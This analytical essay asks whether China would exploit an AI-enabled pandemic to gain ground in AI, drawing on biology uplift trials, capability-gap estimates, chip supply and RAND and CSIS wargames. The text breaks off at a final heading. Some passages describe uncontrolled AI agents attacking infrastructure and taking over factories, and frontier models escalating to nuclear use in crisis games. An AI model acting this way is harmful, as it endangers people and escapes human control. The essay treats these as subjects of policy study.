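# Would China exploit an AI-enabled pandemic to advance its own AI capabilities?

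## The question and the terms it depends on

An AI-enabled pandemic is one whose pathogen someone designed or produced with substantial help from artificial intelligence, whether the release was deliberate or accidental. Nobody has documented one. American analysts who consider how one might unfold are concerned partly about China, whose AI developers are the closest rivals to American ones. Some expect the Chinese government to use such a pandemic to gain ground in AI while other countries are dealing with the disease.

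In a simple version of the scenario, a virus that someone designed with an AI model escapes from a laboratory and spreads around the world within weeks. American officials know that AI played a part but not whose model it was, and they face demands to switch off the most capable systems. Before they decide, they have to guess what Beijing will do with its own AI programme, because the United States could lose its lead if only American companies pause. Some analysts favour unilateral action, meaning measures the United States takes without waiting for allies or China to agree. Others favour allied coordination, meaning measures it agrees and carries out with allied governments, with or without limited dealings with China.

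### Five kinds of conduct

In ordinary use, "exploit" covers very different acts. Critics could apply it to a Chinese company that keeps training a model during the pandemic, a health ministry that hides early cases, or a government that trades medicine for computer chips. It helps to distinguish five kinds of conduct, illustrated below with invented examples from the scenario just described.

*Cooperation* is conduct that helps the shared response to the pandemic. For example, Chinese scientists might publish the virus's genome within days, or a Chinese AI company might give foreign investigators its records of who used its model.

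*Concealment* is withholding information that others need, as when a provincial health bureau tells hospitals to stop reporting cases. This may do enormous harm, but a government can hide an outbreak purely to escape blame, without considering AI.

*Continuation* means developing AI at the pace planned before the crisis. For example, a company in Beijing releases a new model in May, as scheduled, while its American competitors have suspended their releases. The gap between them narrows even though the Chinese company hasn't changed its plans.

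*Defensive acceleration* means speeding up AI work that responds to the emergency. For example, the Chinese government might assign thousands of chips to vaccine design. The chips and what the engineers learned would still be useful after the pandemic, so outsiders would find this conduct the hardest to distinguish from the exploitation they fear.

*Exploitation*, or opportunistic behaviour, is using a crisis to gain an advantage one would not otherwise have, at the expense of others or of the common response. Beijing would be exploiting a pandemic if, for example, it held back virus samples until Washington loosened its export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or related technology abroad.

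These labels can apply to other countries too. An American administration would also be exploiting the crisis if it used the pandemic to push through trade restrictions it had long wanted for unrelated reasons. A state can also do several of these things at once, or move from one to another, such as from concealment in January to cooperation in March.

### The test, and the trouble with intent

China exploits the pandemic if it gains an advantage it would not have gained without the crisis, by means it would not otherwise have used. The company that keeps to its May release gains on its rivals only because of the pandemic, but this is not exploitation because it would have released in May anyway. In the case of the samples, both the advantage and the leverage used to gain it exist only because people are ill.

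The vaccine programme is harder to classify because it uses new means and may leave China with a new advantage. Whether it counts as exploitation therefore depends on who is made worse off, not just on the counterfactual. Nobody is worse off if China uses the chips to develop vaccines and shares the results, but China's gain leaves other countries worse off if the programme is a cover for buying chips that it then uses to train general-purpose models.

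Applying the test requires a baseline of what China intended before the outbreak, and part of that is public. In written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described two national programmes, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, which aim to bring AI into fields including manufacturing, healthcare, drug discovery and scientific research. If Chinese spending on AI for drug discovery jumped after an outbreak, part of the increase would therefore be what these plans already called for, and only the rest would need explaining. Chan also argued that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. If he is right, a sudden state-led rush towards the most powerful general models during a pandemic would be stronger evidence of a departure from earlier plans than any amount of medical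 AI.

Strong evidence of exploitation would include orders dated after the outbreak that redirect chips from medical to general work, or explicit conditions attached to medical aid. A jump in distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities, would also be strong evidence if officials had timed it for weeks when American security staff were off sick. A triumphant editorial in a party newspaper would be weak evidence. Zilan Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers regularly mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative of the whole. An analyst looking for exploitation in a crisis would be prone to the same mistakes.

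Motive is hard to infer even from good evidence of conduct. Outside observers can sometimes see that a data centre is running, but rarely what it is running or why. "China" also refers to several actors, and a private company may release a model to beat a domestic competitor without any instruction from the state. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack or an outbreak, could take months or fail. In the meantime, official silence in Beijing would be compatible with guilt, embarrassment or ignorance.

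Another complication is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. For example, Washington might tighten chip controls in the first week because it expects exploitation, and Chinese companies might respond by stockpiling chips. The stockpile will then look like proof that Washington was right, even though it would not have existed without both the pandemic and the American controls. Because analysts can observe so little directly, they rely partly on tabletop exercises, such as the Viral Uplift exercises of the American research institute RAND. These are structured discussions in which participants play decision-makers facing a fictional crisis.

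### How far AI helps people make biological weapons

The scenario presupposes that an AI model could substantially help someone trying to produce a dangerous virus. The most direct public evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to work without guidance through tasks that stand in for part of the laboratory work of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

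That result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few participants finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a considerable help. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. But participants didn't have to do some of the work a real project would demand, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

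The bigger limitation is that the trial tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also studied novices, who often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, so it offers little guidance about a pandemic started by a trained virologist.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already argued, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that models from 2024 could guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They said safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people supposedly cannot get from written instructions. Their evidence is what the models wrote in conversation. Hong and colleagues measured what people managed to do in the lab, which is the better measure for novices, but a trial with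 only nine finishers cannot refute Brent and McKelvey's argument.

Assessments from later in 2026 fall between these positions. Steph Guerra, lead author of an August RAND report on safeguards, says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that AI capabilities in biology are advancing very fast but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". In the same week, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in drug development. The company keeps protein design and other research-biology abilities of its most capable model out of general access, out of concern that they could help people develop bioweapons. The restriction shows that Anthropic takes these abilities seriously enough to withhold them, but it is indirect evidence and does not establish that the model could guide a beginner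 through every step of making a weapon.

### How large the AI gap is

The AI gap is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a stated measure. Commentators often confuse it with the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. The two lags can differ, since Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a service and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

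The Chinese lag affects what Beijing stands to gain if American companies pause, while the open-weight lag is relevant to how a pandemic might start. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it, so the open-weight lag is a rough guide to how long an ability stays behind a company's controls before anyone can use it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, every frontier model (the most capable general model of its time) from 2023 through December 2025, when the data end, was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

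The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, lagged American models by about eight months. CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the models' right and wrong answers. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. On the resulting scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are roughly twelve times as good. CAISI converted the score into months by finding an American model that performed similarly, GPT-5, which was released about eight months before DeepSeek's model. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the lag was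 about two months.

Later figures point in both directions. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the arrival of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, suggested that an assumed US lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. In October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the best Chinese model just 3% behind on LiveBench, a public ranking, down from 15% earlier in the year. That difference in scores can't be converted directly into months. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a conditional estimate that the lag could reach nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

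Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag on cyber tasks alone, of six to seven months in October. The newest figure, from 3 December 2026, comes from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, whose work HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises in Japanese. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka's list also includes an American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind on release, so long lags are not limited to Chinese open-weight models.

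Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In late October the testing company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that tests with private questions or hidden answers carried 60% of the weight, and gave more weight to practical tasks. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although its weights weren't out yet, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which had come within 3% on LiveBench, scored 32 on the new index against the leader's 58.

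At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models seem to be three to nine months behind the best American ones, and probably closer to nine on tasks they were not specifically trained for. The lag comes from a shortage of compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make Americans comfortable, nobody had a clear answer.

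These numbers also limit what anyone could prove after a pandemic. The gap on Epoch AI's index has ranged from four to 14 months without such a crisis, and within 2026 the choice of test alone could shift an estimate by half a year. If China gained three months on the United States during an outbreak, the change would be well within ordinary variation, so an accusation of exploitation would have to rest on how China made the gain.

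## What crisis exercises show about expectations of China

Several research institutes have begun to run exercises on crises caused by AI. The closest to the escaped-virus scenario is RAND's Viral Uplift. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, a mix of senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the exercise, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons.

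### The Viral Uplift exercises

Viral Uplift is part of the "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term that often means AI able to do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the series' usual format. A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Between ten and 16 people typically play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. After an expert briefs them, the players discuss what the crisis means for American security, consider courses of action drafted by their fictional staffs, and recommend a response to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually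 for the worse, and they repeat the process.

RAND sets the stories 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little. Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then search the notes for the judgments the players' advice depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they thought the government should have written beforehand.

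In Viral Uplift, the advice depended on a few such judgments. Players had to decide whether AI worsens existing biological threats or creates new kinds. They had to judge where the thresholds for deterrence and escalation lay, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They also had to decide whether to restrict AI models or focus on the actors who might misuse them.

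That last choice has the most bearing on China. Restrictions would fall first on American companies, so an official who favours restrictions has to consider whether Chinese companies will keep developing AI. An official who would rather pursue the people seeking weapons can leave American development alone, with little risk to the American lead. Two officials with the same view of Beijing could therefore give opposite advice. Someone who sees AI as only a force multiplier might reject a pause without considering China.

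The capabilities participants prioritised most were better biological surveillance and early warning. They also asked for ways to monitor and analyse the spread of weapons and the means to make them, and for more intelligence and counterintelligence. All of this would be useful whatever China did. Intelligence on Chinese laboratories and data centres from before the outbreak would also provide part of the baseline for judging whether China was exploiting the pandemic or continuing what it was already doing.

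ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short third-party digest, adds that the exercises suggested advanced AI capabilities probably can't be contained, and that players consistently prioritized resilience, for instance through more medical countermeasures. If so, many players may have seen little point in a pause, with or without China. However, RAND's own summary doesn't include the judgment about containment, so that judgment is weak support for any argument.

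In RAND's summary of the results, Shenk and colleagues don't mention China and refer to rival states only as a group. They don't report how many participants expected any of those states to take advantage of the pandemic, or how many preferred acting alone to acting with allies. The summary is therefore not evidence that American officials expect China to exploit a pandemic, or that they are divided over how to respond. The exercise's scenario does include a race between competitors, but RAND's designers wrote it in beforehand, so it doesn't show what participants expected. The competitors are also racing for biological weapons, not using a pandemic to build better AI.

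### Robot Insurgency and the problem of the unknown culprit

China is much more prominent in the Robot Insurgency exercises, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. They concern a cyberattack, but the players face the same difficulty as officials in a pandemic of uncertain origin. In the first turn, someone has attacked autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. The briefing contains no information about who did it. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

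In all four runs, players argued about who the most likely culprit was, because nearly all their other decisions depended on the answer. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, players might want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need Beijing's help within days to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that players saw these options as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise rapidly against China while asking it for deep collaboration.

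A group that wrongly assumed China was guilty and acted on that in the first week would have mobilised against the country whose help it needed in the second. The players learned the answer after a week of game time, but officials in a real pandemic might have to act on a guess for much longer, and that guess would affect how they interpreted everything else China did.

Players dealt with the uncertainty partly by looking for measures that would make sense whoever was guilty. The measures they listed were strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military assets, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In a pandemic, the early-warning systems that the Viral Uplift players wanted would also make sense whoever was guilty.

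Officials can also assign blame based on context when they lack proof. In an exercise report that The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted, players facing a cyberattack with Russia as the suspect disagreed about whether to wait for certainty. One said, "We should be willing to jump the gun," while others doubted that they could justify retaliation to allies without firm attribution. In the parallel China scenario, a move against Taiwan and an American military mobilisation seemed to make players less concerned about establishing who was responsible. Blaming China may have been sensible, but players inferred its responsibility from surrounding events rather than forensic evidence. If an outbreak coincided with tension over Taiwan, officials might likewise blame China for a virus that had escaped from a private laboratory in a third country.

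Robot Insurgency also contains the most direct statement of the fear that a rival will take advantage. Smith and colleagues write that participants had strong concerns about China and other states, and wanted options to deter "opportunistic aggression" while the United States was dealing with the attack. This is evidence that experienced Americans worry about opportunism in an AI crisis. But "aggression" suggests military action, and the example players gave elsewhere in the discussion was the Taiwan Strait. Nothing in the report suggests that they feared a Chinese sprint in AI research. Smith and colleagues also don't say in how many runs the concern arose, although they give such counts for most of their other findings. And in RAND's first-turn scenario, the government was already considering military options against states implicated in the attack, which would have led players to think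 about hostile states.

In the same report, participants in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They recommended opening a back channel to Beijing on that danger before a crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with it. The same participants wanted deterrence against some contingencies and communication with Beijing for others, and their advice depended on what they believed had happened.

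In every run, at least some of the American participants argued that the United States would need AI-enabled defences against AI-enabled attacks. They wanted a plan for continuing research and development during the global emergency so that they could build and deploy such defences quickly. A Chinese committee given the same briefing would have the same reason for defensive acceleration, but each side might suspect the other's programme.

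The choice of participants also matters. By RAND's count, the four runs had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government principals and staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. RAND selected officials mainly for their work on AI policy or national security, and analysts for their familiarity with AI and its security implications. Knowledge of Chinese politics was not a criterion, though some participants may have had it. Everyone played an American, so no one was assigned to explain Beijing's view of the crisis or to object when others misjudged it.

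### Two Moonshots and the value of being first

In Two Moonshots, an exercise that RAND ran six times, the crisis is Chinese progress in AI. US intelligence in the scenario reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks the US government for direct support.

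Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants' advice varied with their beliefs about AI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response that would require cutting short the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American AI at the expense of stability between the US and China. Participants who put more weight on the dangers of AI to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

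A simple calculation shows why belief in a first-mover advantage has so much influence. Suppose that acting against China would do the United States an amount of harm C, that losing the lead would do it harm L, and that p is the probability of losing the lead unless it acts. If acting would certainly prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. If C is 10, someone who puts L at 20 would need p to be above one half to justify acting, while someone who puts L at 1,000 would need it to be only just over 1%. The two could recommend opposite policies even if they agreed entirely about Beijing's intentions.

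The calculation leaves out the chance that acting makes things worse, for example by provoking the race it was meant to prevent. Including that chance would raise both people's thresholds but still leave them far apart, and more information about Chinese plans might not bring them closer. The calculation also suggests that the distinction between continuation and exploitation, though essential for judging blame, may matter little to someone who strongly believes in first-mover advantage. If a few months' lead decides everything, a Chinese company that merely keeps to its schedule during an American pause is as threatening as one that cheats.

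Two Moonshots cannot show whether participants would have expected a Chinese crash programme, because RAND told them there was one. That premise is also contested, since Kyle Chan has testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. Predd and colleagues report that players felt a need to judge whether the technical claims implicit in China's timetable were credible. But players still responded to the scenario they were given, often by proposing to speed up American AI development. Many called for capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some identified sensitive or even classified data that the government could open to American laboratories.

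### Exercises with a player for China

In Intelligence Rising, a game about possible futures of AI, separate players represent governments and companies. These can include China and the United States, and firms such as Google, Baidu and Tencent. Drawing on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) highlight the destabilising effect of races, the importance of international cooperation for reducing catastrophic risks, and the difficulty of aligning corporate with national interests.

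The separate seats are an advantage over RAND's format because the players for Baidu and Beijing may want different things, which is more realistic than a single "China" with one purpose. The findings on races are harder to interpret because the designers built the game around conditions resembling a race, and meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as to explore possible futures. Races in the game are therefore weak evidence of how likely races are in reality. The game is more informative about how races get worse and what it takes to stop them, since the players had to work that out for themselves. However, these patterns concern races in general, and the lessons that Gruetzemacher and colleagues emphasise are not specifically about Chinese conduct.

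A human player representing China also relies on their own assumptions about the country. An American generalist will make the moves they think Beijing would make, and if the other players find those moves convincing, it may be because they share the same assumptions. A specialist in Chinese politics would do better, and could explain, for example, which ministry would have to agree before a company handed over its records. But the specialist's moves would still be one person's informed guess, made in an afternoon without the pressures a Chinese leader faces.

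On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran an exercise in which an AI agent played China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the United States. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, of which five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five were connected with AI, such as the software that plans shipments. To win a target, a side needed three more tokens on it than its opponent.

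The agent first focused on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport nodes, it kept attacking ports and also attacked the logistics software and IT services that connect shippers, carriers and government customers. In the third move, it attacked undefended AI software, corrupting the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. CSIS concluded that the game showed how effectively a trained agent could mimic Beijing.

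That conclusion goes further than the game supports. The agent's moves resembled past Chinese operations, but this was to be expected because it had learned from them. A better test would compare its choices with decisions by Chinese leaders that it had not seen in training, but CSIS reports no such comparison. The rules also favoured an attacker who concentrated tokens on fewer targets. Suppose each side has 30 tokens. If the defender puts three on each of the ten targets, an attacker who puts six on each of five targets wins all five. Such an attacker would look cunning and opportunistic whatever country it represented. Neither the agent's training material nor its role gave it much reason to offer help or share information, which are among the choices that matter most in a pandemic.

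AI players may also have tendencies of their own. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses experiments in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three frontier models play nuclear crisis games against one another. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many crises, so how readily a model escalates is a poor guide to how the state it represents would act. Likewise, if an AI agent playing China in a simulated pandemic exploited every opportunity, that would be weak evidence of what China would do.

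### Exercises beyond Washington

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, also held a pandemic exercise with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes the scenario for senior leaders, in which an extremist group uses AI to engineer a new strain of enterovirus, a common family of viruses. Its deliberate release starts a pandemic that causes more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

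The choice of culprit probably shapes a discussion of China more than the size of the disaster does. Every government can oppose an extremist group, and when Robot Insurgency players considered terrorists as the culprits, they thought of a coalition that included Beijing. Viral Uplift begins with an accident and then adds states racing for weapons, which gives players more reason to suspect other governments. Participants in the two pandemic exercises might have reached different views on whether China would cooperate if the opening scenarios had been swapped, even though they would have learned nothing new about China.

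American allies have also held crisis exercises. RAND's European arm, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, ran three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing open-weight model appears with equal capabilities and few safety constraints, and the cabinet loses the leverage it had in the first turn.

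The second turn has a close parallel in a pandemic. Washington could order American companies to withdraw the models that helped to create a virus, then find that anyone could already download a comparable model. Somebody trying to make a second virus would hardly care where that model's developer was based. But if the developer was Chinese, officials might think China was exploiting the pandemic when the developer was only continuing what it had done before. Like RAND's American sessions, the European ones each involved only one cabinet. They can show how officials reason about their own country's options, but no ally had to respond to a decision that Washington had already taken, as happens when the United States acts first and consults afterwards.

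### How much weight the results can bear

These exercises are smaller than their participant counts suggest, because people in the same room persuade one another. For most purposes, ten runs with 119 participants amount to ten observations. With only four runs, as in Robot Insurgency, a point that just half of all similar groups would raise still has about a 1 in 16 chance of coming up every time. The public's reaction came up in two of those four runs, which is statistically consistent with anything from about 7% to 93% of such groups raising it. These figures assume that the groups were a random sample, but they weren't, because RAND found some of its players through recommendations from others it had invited.

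Critics writing in War on the Rocks, a defence and security magazine, make a related complaint about wargames in general. They say that wargames are usually run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, because resources are scarce, and that other sciences would not accept this. They add that players' backgrounds produce biases that organisers struggle to measure, and that games give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. This last bias is a particular problem when studying opportunism. People who join a game expect to do something, and carrying on as before is dull to play. A player representing China will therefore look for a way to use the pandemic, and players representing the United States will look for a way to stop it. The games probably overstate both exploitation and the response to it, and understate the chance that countries would carry on as before.

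Girven, one of the researchers behind RAND's series, describes its aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. An exercise can be useful for preparedness even if the players are wrong about Beijing. For example, it may reveal that nobody knows whom to call there, or that the government has no means of tracing a rogue AI to its owner.

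The exercises are also better evidence about the United States than about China. Several Robot Insurgency players had held senior posts, including as deputy secretaries, and people with similar careers would advise a president in a real crisis. When such people say that a Chinese attack would require a response designed to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan, they indicate what Washington might do. Chinese planners can read the published reports and may prepare for such a response, so the players' beliefs, even if mistaken, could contribute to a security dilemma.

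Better-designed games could separate some of the causes of players' suspicion. Smith and colleagues say that future players of Robot Insurgency might be able to attribute the attack quickly. If those groups were much less concerned about China than the first four, much of the earlier suspicion must have come from not knowing who was responsible. Organisers could run a similar test with a pandemic by randomly assigning groups to scenarios that differ only in the origin of the virus. They could have specialists in Chinese politics play China, with the option to cooperate or delay as well as attack. Before the first turn, the specialists could write down what they expected Beijing to do in an actual outbreak. Their predictions would still be opinions, but people could check them against what China did in the next outbreak.

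## How a pandemic could speed or slow China's AI development

If China tried to use a pandemic to catch up in AI, it would still need chips, electricity, skilled people and money. It has plenty of electricity and skilled people, but it is badly short of chips, and its AI companies are running short of money. A pandemic that eased neither shortage could still narrow the gap with the United States, but mainly by slowing American AI development.

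### What limits Chinese AI now

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese developers can use computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or a little over an eighth of the world's supply. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a common unit. Chinese manufacturers made chips equal to about 900,000 H100s, while legal imports and smuggling each added roughly 450,000. The largest and least certain part, about a million, is in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely.

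China adds to this stock slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Huawei has relied partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

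The shortage already affects how Chinese companies work. In November, DeepSeek limited the length of the documents its chatbot would read, to free computing power for training, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity.

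The same report says China matches or beats the United States in engineering talent and access to energy. China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over the next five years it will add almost six times as much as the United States, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom* (2026). Its data centres have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, second only to the United States, which has about 56. But customers have been slow to fill new Chinese data centres, partly because both domestic and imported chips are scarce, according to Goldman Sachs research summarised in World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國*. American developers are instead short of power, and University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the US shortfall will be 47 gigawatts by 2028.

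Money is a growing constraint. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* expects Chinese capital spending on AI to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), which would still leave the build-out at only 15–20% of the American level. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that financing would probably be more decisive than chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). But in a crisis lasting months, chips probably matter more, since extra money can't buy chips that nobody has the capacity to make. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to The Straits Times'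 *Jensen Huang is back*.

### How China could gain

If American companies restricted or paused their models while Chinese companies carried on, China would gain ground without more chips or any easing of its other limits. But the gain might be smaller than it looks. Taking the best American models offline would also stop Chinese companies from distilling them, and imitation gets harder as a follower approaches the leader. If American companies stopped releasing models but kept training them in private, public rankings would show the gap closing when the real gap had hardly changed.

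Distillation eases China's chip shortage because copying a skill from a stronger model generally takes less computing power than developing it from scratch. American companies have been trying to stop it. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that these efforts and the chip restrictions together amount to a short-term "total lockdown". A pandemic could weaken the companies' defences if security teams were ill or busy with the emergency. Automated systems would keep blocking suspicious accounts, but there would be fewer people to notice a new way around them.

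Stealing a model's trained parameters would save China even more, because it would not have to pay to train the model. But China would still need chips to serve the model to customers and to train its successor, so after this one-time gain, its progress would again depend on its own supply of chips.

**Bargaining.** Beijing could offer medical supplies or critical minerals in return for looser export controls. Of the possible gains, this would relieve the chip shortage most directly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if American companies sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, Chinese manufacturers could not supply as much computing power themselves until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so such a sale would roughly double the total that ChinaTalk estimates. The Institute for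 Progress, an American think tank, calculates that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI computing power as China in 2026, depending on how one measures the chips. It says exports would significantly erode that advantage.

But Beijing has limited imports of American chips. It has urged companies to use Chinese chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, The Straits Times reports. By the same conversion, that shipment was equivalent to about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. Chinese negotiators might therefore prefer to ask for high-bandwidth memory or chip-making tools, which would strengthen the domestic industry. Memory could help fairly quickly, because it is what Huawei lacks most. New chip-making tools would probably take too long to install to affect AI development during the crisis.

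**Emergency funding.** State money would help companies whose AI spending exceeds their income. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's free cash flow (the cash left after investment) was minus 69 billion yuan and Alibaba's was minus 34.5 billion, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. But SMIC's chip factories are almost at capacity, so a subsidy paid during the outbreak would mostly determine which Chinese company received the scarce chips.

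Access to patient records and virus samples could help more, because specialised models need less computing power. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that even firms training their own specialised models don't need very high-end computing. Chinese AI for diagnosis or drug design might therefore advance quickly during a pandemic despite the chip shortage. The data would do much less to improve a general model's ability to write software or plan long projects. Much of the benefit might also come late. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that countries need to have datasets, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis.

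**Study of the tools behind the virus.** If the person who designed the virus had used an open-weight model, Chinese laboratories could already download it and would learn little more about how the model worked from the pandemic. If the person had used a closed American model, the Chinese government might ask for access as part of a joint investigation. The developer could share records of the relevant conversations without handing over the model, and those records would be more useful for understanding the misuse than for building another model. Chinese researchers would probably learn something about safeguards, and perhaps about weapons, but this seems unlikely to ease any of the limits on their general models.

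### How China could lose

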